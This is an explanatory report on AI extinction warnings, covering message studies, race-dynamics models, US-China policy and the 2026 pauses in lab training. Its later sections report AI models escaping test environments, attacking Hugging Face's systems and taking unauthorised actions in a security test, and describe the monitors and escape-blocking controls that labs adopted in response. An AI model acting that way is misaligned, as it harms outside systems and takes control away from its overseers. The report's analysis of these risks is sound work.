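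Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on aligning AI with human intentions, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of the scenario above 10% within the next decade. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Such endorsements would be expected to feed an informational cascade, because most readers cannot assess a claim about superintelligence but can see that people who still work for the accused company agree with it. The attention may also have partly caused the endorsements, since colleagues are more likely to comment on a post that is already widely discussed. The endorsements therefore help more to explain how the post went from popular to huge than why it became popular.

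**Chance.** A post can reach a large audience because the right account shared it in its first hour, or because a platform's algorithm happened to favour it. Lichtenberg notes that almost arbitrary events can start an informational cascade, in which a message's visible popularity attracts more people to it. An equally good post that narrowly fails to start a cascade goes unnoticed. On this view, there may be no deep reason why Coxon rather than Sharma drew the attention.

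Three posts are too few to show how much each of the five or more possible causes contributed. The incidents and the endorsements are the strongest candidates, because both distinguish Coxon's post from the other two and both bear directly on whether the warning was believable. Chance probably had a large effect on exactly how many people it reached. If another resignation with similar backing and a similar message reached only a million people, luck or novelty would look more important than the public's readiness to listen.

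### Why reach is no evidence of truth

The number of people who see a warning is evidence that it is true only if true warnings tend to spread further than false ones. The three resignations suggest that any such tendency is weak. All three researchers thought AI companies were taking too little care, but their audiences differed a hundredfold. If Coxon was right about the companies in September, Sharma was probably right to be alarmed in February, when few people were listening.

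The same reasoning supports Coxon against his critics. Lichtenberg observes that Kuran and Sunstein's theory does not require the original claim to be false, and that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. If a belief spread by repetition, its popularity is not a reason to hold it, but this does not change the strength of the original reasons.

Agreement with a claim is stronger evidence when the people repeating it have independent knowledge. Hubinger studies the problem professionally, so his agreement is stronger evidence than thousands of reposts from people who first thought about it that week. But Hubinger and Benton are not fully independent of Coxon, because they had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades that take hold within a small group without affecting the rest of society. The endorsements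 are also better evidence that Coxon's colleagues fear a catastrophe than that one will happen, since employees are very well placed to confirm their colleagues' fears but have no comparable way to confirm the prediction.

### Which messages move people

An experiment from the year before Coxon's post gave campaigners a reason to avoid talking about extinction. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The average respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages, which let the researchers score all 18 on one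 scale.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

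The method measures relative appeal. Respondents had to choose the least compelling of four messages even if they found all four convincing, so existential risk could come last and still persuade people. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale. A better-written warning about extinction might similarly have raised the existential risk theme's score, though probably not to the level of jobs.

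Choosing a message on a screen is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead to fewer calls to legislators than its score suggests.

Eleven months after this test, Coxon's post warning about extinction passed 100 million views. This is compatible with the test's result, because a post can spread widely if a minority find it gripping enough to share, even if the average person would rather hear about jobs. Many of those who saw the post may also have done nothing about it. The summer's incidents could also have made extinction seem less abstract than it did in 2025. Repeating the test after September 2026 would show whether they did.

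A longer and more demanding presentation can change what people believe, at least immediately afterwards. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after.

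The survey used a version of Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or disempowerment in which respondents had to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

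| How much respondents had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. They may have relied more on a confident speaker because they had little information of their own, or they may have been hearing good arguments for the first time. The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

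The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and even beforehand their median estimate was ten times the 5% median among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. Some may have raised their answers because they felt it was expected of them, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. The result shows that an hour of argument can move interested people a little, but it is weak evidence of how the same hour would affect the average voter.

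### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention to catastrophe does harm even if the warnings are sincere. They argue that it takes time away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems and sexual images faked without consent, and spends it on imagined disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

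Müller and Spielkamp make the fullest version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary, but they object to expected-value reasoning that counts all future generations, because it lets even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive today. They also think that putting present harms second suits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by studying a distant danger while avoiding accountability for what their products do now. Scientific American published a related complaint that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics.

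Müller and Spielkamp cite Open Philanthropy, which has given $336 million to AI safety research, as evidence that resources follow attention. A fellowship it funded also placed a staff member in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about catastrophe have money and access. Showing displacement would also require knowing what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator, and without AI safety it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on work against algorithmic discrimination.

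*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

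The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

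In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, calculated from the figures that Hoes and Gilardi report, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

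*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The study concerns opinions, but the critics are at least as worried about budgets and legislation. A participant can give high ratings to both discrimination and extinction, while a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing months of news coverage.

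Other evidence on displacement is thin. Existential risks received little of the news coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, probably too little to crowd out much else in the press. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 along with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news of a teenager's death. Worry about one AI risk may have led people to look up another. Both findings predate September 2026, when extinction became a much bigger story, and neither concerns funding or legislators' time. Comparing grants and committee hearings before and after that month would test the critics' claim more fairly.

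How much concern about everyday harms competes with concern about catastrophes probably also depends on the remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers could begin as responses to everyday harms and later help prevent catastrophes. The time legislators spend on those measures can serve both causes, while time spent on rules for chatbot companions or limits on the computing power used in training is less likely to.

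## Have warnings about AI sped up its development?

Some people who fear AI think that warnings about it have made the danger worse, because people alarmed by AI founded or financed DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic, which all now build frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agrees. He wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up AI's development, partly by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

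There is good evidence that fear of AI motivated many of these founders and funders, but it is much harder to show that AI would have advanced more slowly without that fear.

### Three companies and the fears behind them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Peter Thiel, an exception, was a donor to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and Hassabis met him through its annual conference. The people warning about AI therefore helped bring the two together, but their warnings may not be why Thiel invested. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and decided to talk about chess, which Thiel loved. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.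 Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Fear of AI had a more direct role in the founding of OpenAI. Arguments by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded Elon Musk that AI was dangerous, and he hoped at first that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge from it. According to an early blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hassabis pointed out that the AI would follow them there. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, about how a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He co-founded OpenAI 16 months later.

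*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails in which the founders went from fearing AI to building it. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world. His argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody could stop AI, which he did not defend. He promised to support regulation, but suggested holding back a letter about it until the new laboratory had got going.

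The emails express both a fear that AI will escape everyone's control and a fear that the wrong person will control it. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of wanting "one mind to rule the world". Tech Emails, a website that publishes exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, quotes a later message to Musk about a shared concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do anything a human can. Fear of losing control gives everyone a reason to slow down, but people who fear a rival have a reason to hurry. The early emails are mostly about hiring and catching up with DeepMind.

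A sense of mission helped OpenAI recruit. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, described a Facebook researcher who earned $800,000 a year and was close to accepting about $300,000 in salary and bonus from OpenAI, although the pay cut was a worry. New recruits could take the bonus as shares, which might have been worth more later. AI progress depends heavily on skilled people, so a warning could plausibly speed it up by helping a lab hire them. But many of OpenAI's recruits would otherwise have done similar work at Google or Facebook, so OpenAI's gain came partly at those companies' expense.

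OpenAI even used openness to recruit. Weeks after its launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy because it attracted researchers. Competition also led OpenAI to drop its plan to remain a nonprofit. The company has since written that its structure had to change to attract the capital it needed.

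Musk's fear of AI led him to fund both safety research and OpenAI, a company that made AI more capable. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from him.

Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had led much of the work on GPT-3, an early large language model. They left and started Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another donor to AI safety, invested in its first funding round. Critics think these researchers accelerated AI twice, by making language models much larger at OpenAI and then by giving OpenAI a serious competitor.

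### What would have happened without them?

Most of the field began developing without any prompting from warnings about AI. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two ordinary graphics chips, and Google and Facebook were soon hiring the leading researchers. OpenAI's founders knew they were joining a race others had started. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because a figure like $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and any company with enough money could buy the chips to run it.

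Public worry is even less likely to have caused this progress. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, few Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, so AI had advanced that far with very little public attention to the risk.

Other companies had the same methods as OpenAI but might not have used them as soon. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on making language models larger. Google had its own conversational model in 2022 but had not released it to the public, and it hurried to catch up after ChatGPT became popular. Even if something similar would have happened eventually, OpenAI probably brought the present competition forward, though no one knows whether by months or by years.

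A worried investor's effect on AI development depends on whether others would have provided the money anyway. Tallinn accepts that people can fairly question why someone who fears AI invests in it, but he argues that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would have financed Anthropic without him. This is convincing for Anthropic in 2021, but less so for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors would consider such a company. Thiel's $2.25 million was tiny by later standards, but it may have been the hardest of these investments to replace.

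*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* also objects to a grant from Open Philanthropy, the large funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy had just made the biggest grant in its history to OpenAI, larger than its recent grants to four organisations concerned with long-term safety combined. The post says OpenAI was probably not working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case the main harm would be to divert money and attention from people who were. OpenAI now builds some of the most capable models in the world, so the post's other worry, about a race with DeepMind, seems better founded today.

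Defenders of these companies think that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, people who do not worry would build it instead, and a short delay might not make up for that. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also said publicly that AI could cause extinction, which other executives in their place might have denied. Critics answer that eminent scientists would have warned of the danger anyway once they saw impressive models, and that the public could then have sided with them against the industry. The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a given speed-up does, which the safety researcher Paul Christiano has tried to estimate.

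On this evidence, warnings had a clearer effect on who builds frontier models than on how fast the models improve. That could still matter, because the people in charge decide how much to test a model and whether to release it.

### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Warnings could also speed up AI development by working as advertisements. LeCun sees this vested interest in chief executives, who could profit from talk of doom without believing in it. But people can dislike how the industry talks about its products and still think the products are dangerous. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, objects to "cult-like deference toward all-powerful computer systems" in the recent warnings, yet still wants the United States and China to slow their race.

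Some critics suspect a political motive instead. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would protect the companies already ahead. President Trump went further in September 2026 and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026).

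The usual reply is that many warnings come from people who gave something up to make them. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hinton left Google. Bostrom had no AI product to sell when he wrote *Superintelligence*. Resigning makes it less likely that a warning is meant to promote the employer, although former employees may still have a financial interest if they keep shares in the company.

This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show what effect they had. A warning from someone who has resigned in protest is more believable than one from a chief executive, so it could do more to persuade investors to fund AI.

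OpenAI's launch suggests that its founders did not think warnings of catastrophe were the best way to attract money or talent. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and that everyone would read the opening summary. In their drafts of that summary, they wrote about benefiting humanity and making AI widely available, and neither mentioned a catastrophe. Tallinn, who has invested in many technology companies, thinks it is harder to raise money for a product if you admit that it might do more harm than good. Warnings could still attract investors who already expect to profit from AI. A proper test would compare companies whose leaders talk about extinction with similar companies whose leaders do not, but there are too few frontier developers to do this convincingly.

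### How a race can make everyone less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why developers might take risks that none of them wants. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first.

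Only the winner's safety level matters after that. If it is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that do not know how capable either of them is, with μ and e both equal to 1. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One team considers lowering its level by 0.01, which would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it, and losing is worth nothing. Against that, in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster:

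gain from cutting safety = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

cost of cutting safety = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety level, and its rival has the same reason to cut. They keep going until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the cost are both 0.005 and neither team can do better by changing its own level. Economists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster there is 50%, although both teams would have preferred to race at 0.8, where their chances of winning were the same and a disaster was less likely. For n teams, the formula is:

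chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is at least as large as e × n, the teams choose complete safety and the chance is zero.

The result changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose one has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because a higher one would lower its score below 0.6, which its rival could reach by abandoning safety altogether. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. A larger lead would reduce it, but the average gap between two random teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

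The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, it is safest for teams to know nothing. But if they know something, knowing everything can be safer still, as it is here when enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and less hostility makes everyone safer in the model.

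In the model, a lone team would choose complete safety because it has no competitors. With e and μ at 1 and no information, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, while adding a fifth raises it only from 75% to 80%. Someone who thinks DeepMind had a comfortable lead in 2015 will therefore blame OpenAI for a much larger increase in risk than someone who counts Facebook and Google's other AI researchers as competitors.

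These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. If μ is 2 instead of 1, capability matters more than skipping precautions, and two ignorant teams with maximum enmity choose complete safety. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that no government intervenes and that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, disputed the last assumption, because a team needs some kinds of safety for its AI to work in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files would be hard to sell.

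The model's most important assumption for judging warnings is that every team already understands the danger. It therefore leaves out the most obvious benefit of a warning, which is to make a careless team realise that it could cause a disaster. A warning can still raise the risk in the model by attracting another team, making rivals more hostile or revealing how close they are. The model also has no measure of time, so it shows how a race could reduce safety but not how much sooner AI would arrive.

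### When governments join the race

Countries can also race, and they may distrust each other more than companies do. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) fear that competition between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". Much depends on whether leaders securitise AI, meaning that they treat it as a matter of national survival that justifies exceptional measures.

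Some advocates of slowing AI argue that a moderate amount of government attention could be more dangerous than either a little or a great deal, and they call this middle range the "valley of doom". When officials think little about advanced AI, ordinary worries about jobs or children can still lead to rules that slow it down. Once officials believe that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, they see a foreign rival as the threat and hurry to build AI first. If they then conclude that nobody, including their own country, could control such a system, restraint becomes the sensible policy.

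Their argument implies that the kind of accident matters as much as its size. A terrorist attack that used AI might lead a government to want better AI for its defence. If an AI system escaped its developers with no human enemy behind it, the escape would be harder to blame on another country. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models got out of test environments at American companies, were closer to the second case.

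The main historical example is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work in every country. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto over punishing countries that broke the rules. Neither government trusted the other enough to accept its terms, so the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

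The failure shows that knowing about a terrible danger is not enough to prevent a race. It is poor evidence for the other half of the argument, that more attention would have produced restraint, because both governments had already seen photographs of two destroyed cities. One could reply that their attention was of the wrong kind and that they feared each other more than the bomb, but this makes the theory difficult to test, because any race can be explained the same way.

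Other treaties better support the idea that governments can hold back. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences for the sake of national security, partly because each expected the other to answer a better defence by building more missiles. Countries also agreed that year to ban biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme. An agreement on AI could also be broken in secret if nobody could check what was happening inside another country's data centres.

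American policy in September 2026 had some features of the valley. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that treating technological leadership as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted Trump telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Even Amodei, when he announced that Anthropic would slow down, warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead. But the administration had already put winning the race in the title of its AI plan in 2025, so the warnings of September 2026 did not create this way of thinking, though they may have strengthened it.

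The two governments also started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for discussing its risks and benefits. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said after another meeting in November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", although China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. So far, attention to AI risk has coincided with both rivalry and diplomacy, and the diplomacy has produced no known limit on development.

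### The view from China

Chinese officials' publications do not fit neatly with the view that attention to AI's power usually turns into fear of a foreign rival. If that view were right, the officials should have taken the American warnings mainly as a reason to hurry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the warnings from Anthropic's researchers attracted attention. According to Thorbecke, a Chinese government safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate its own development.

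On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning in Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

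Qing Yuan used the danger to argue for cooperation, saying that no country can manage such risks alone. The essay proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It also opposes treating AI in general as a matter of national security, or putting one country's security above another's, which is close to the opposite of securitisation.

There are reasons not to give the warning about human survival too much weight. It takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay doesn't call for slower development. It objects that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models and calls for poorer countries to get more computing power. China also has an interest in opposing security arguments about AI, because the United States uses them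 to justify restricting exports of advanced chips. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. However, the sentence was deliberate, since Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, meanwhile wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that such companies expect human-level AI but have not yet taken seriously AI far beyond that level. If so, the essay in the party's journal expresses more concern about losing control than some of the companies have, and the Chinese government's response to a model that trains itself would be better evidence of restraint than anything in the essay.

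## Have warnings slowed AI development?

By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that they had interrupted the training of new models for safety reasons, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Four years earlier, even many people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe thought trying to slow its development was hopeless.

### The case for trying

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought people worried about AI risk had given up on slowing its development without much argument. She notes that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, paused their own work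 and then agreed to prohibit certain experiments. Hardly anyone tries to clone people or alter their genes, though countries never explicitly agreed not to, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Economic pressure can also be weaker than people expect. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

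These examples refute the idea that people always build a useful technology as fast as they can, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Drug regulators could already refuse permission for a trial, whereas in 2022 no American agency had that power over the training of an AI model. Also, no giant companies were racing to sell penicillin.

Most objections to slowing down concern who would get ahead. If careful developers hold back, reckless ones may build powerful AI first, and if America holds back, China may. Other critics think a delay of a year or two would achieve nothing, or that regulators know too little to write good rules. Grace answers that even one extra year gives eight billion people more time to find solutions, and that politics and public opinion can change a lot in a year. She also thinks regulators need much less understanding to obstruct an activity than to help it. That is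 probably true, but clumsy rules could obstruct safety research too.

Some people argue that fast progress is safer. If companies hold back while chips keep improving, they create an overhang of available progress not yet taken, and later effort could produce a sudden jump. Safety research may also be more useful on more advanced systems, which would make it better to save any delay for later. Grace thinks these arguments could go either way. The advice to wait before slowing down was easier to accept in 2022 than in 2026, when AI agents had already escaped from test environments.

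Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who predicted that a campaign for slower research would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". This objection has held up poorly. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies were themselves asking for ways to limit the pace.

### When is it rational to race?

Grace also disputes that AI developers are in an arms race, in which each side should build whatever the other does. She illustrates this with a simple game for two players who each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. A player who builds alone can therefore expect:

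−1 + (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10) = −1

The same method gives your expected result in all four cases:

| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

A player does better to build if its rival builds, because building then yields −6, while being the only one to hold back yields −10. If the rival holds back, the player does better to hold back too, and both players would rather that nobody built.

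With these payoffs, a player does best to always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, the player does best to match the rival's choice. If a disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower limit drops to about 8%, because building alone now risks a much larger loss. The upper limit stays at 90%, because holding back doesn't reduce the chance of disaster once the rival has built.

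Grace made these numbers up, and real developers choose how fast to go as well as whether to build. But the game shows why companies that sincerely want to slow down might keep going. Between the two limits, what each player should do depends on what it believes the other is doing, so a promise to hold back does little if nobody can check it.

A developer may do better to focus on safety even if its rival is certain to race. In another of Grace's models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work you do also benefits your rival. If you put everything into safety, you will certainly lose the race, but your rival's AI will be halfway to fully safe. If that halves the risk, the chance of doom falls to 3.5%. Rushing would give you an even chance of winning, but with an AI that still carries the full 7% risk. This result depends on your rival being willing and able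 to use your safety work.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough to get "a decent slow-down", though she admitted that she had little evidence.

### The six-month pause that did not happen

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

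No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said the following month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In July, less than four months after signing, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Google was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December.

The timing of releases is weak evidence of whether the letter slowed development, because training and testing a large model takes many months. No company released a model clearly more capable than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but a gap like that can occur when nobody has slowed down. A company that has just slowed down can also release several models.

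### The pauses of summer 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, differed from the 2023 letter in two ways. Its signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and they wanted the American government's help with pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it) rather than an immediate pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours.

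In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Neither company claimed to have stopped all its research.

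Both companies also changed how they supervise their models. OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, so some of this effort began before the incidents.

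Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' letter. A commentator who posts as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The timing is consistent with that view, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed the letter.

The incidents are a better explanation, though. Companies have an obvious reason to stop training a model that has just attacked someone else's computers, and the new controls dealt with that problem. Google DeepMind employees also signed the letter, but by 2 September Nolan had found only two leading developers that had announced a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the letter had been enough, Google DeepMind should have paused too. Incidents may not have been enough either, since one of Meta's AI systems also got out of a test environment that summer.

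Publicity about extinction played little or no part in the pauses. Coxon published his warning on 8 September, after both companies had disclosed their pauses. News coverage of the attack on Hugging Face may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company would have had reason to act even if the attack had stayed secret. The letter could have made the pauses longer, or made the companies more willing to announce them. Testing this would require records of the companies' internal discussions from July and August.

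Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than each company deciding for itself after something has gone wrong.

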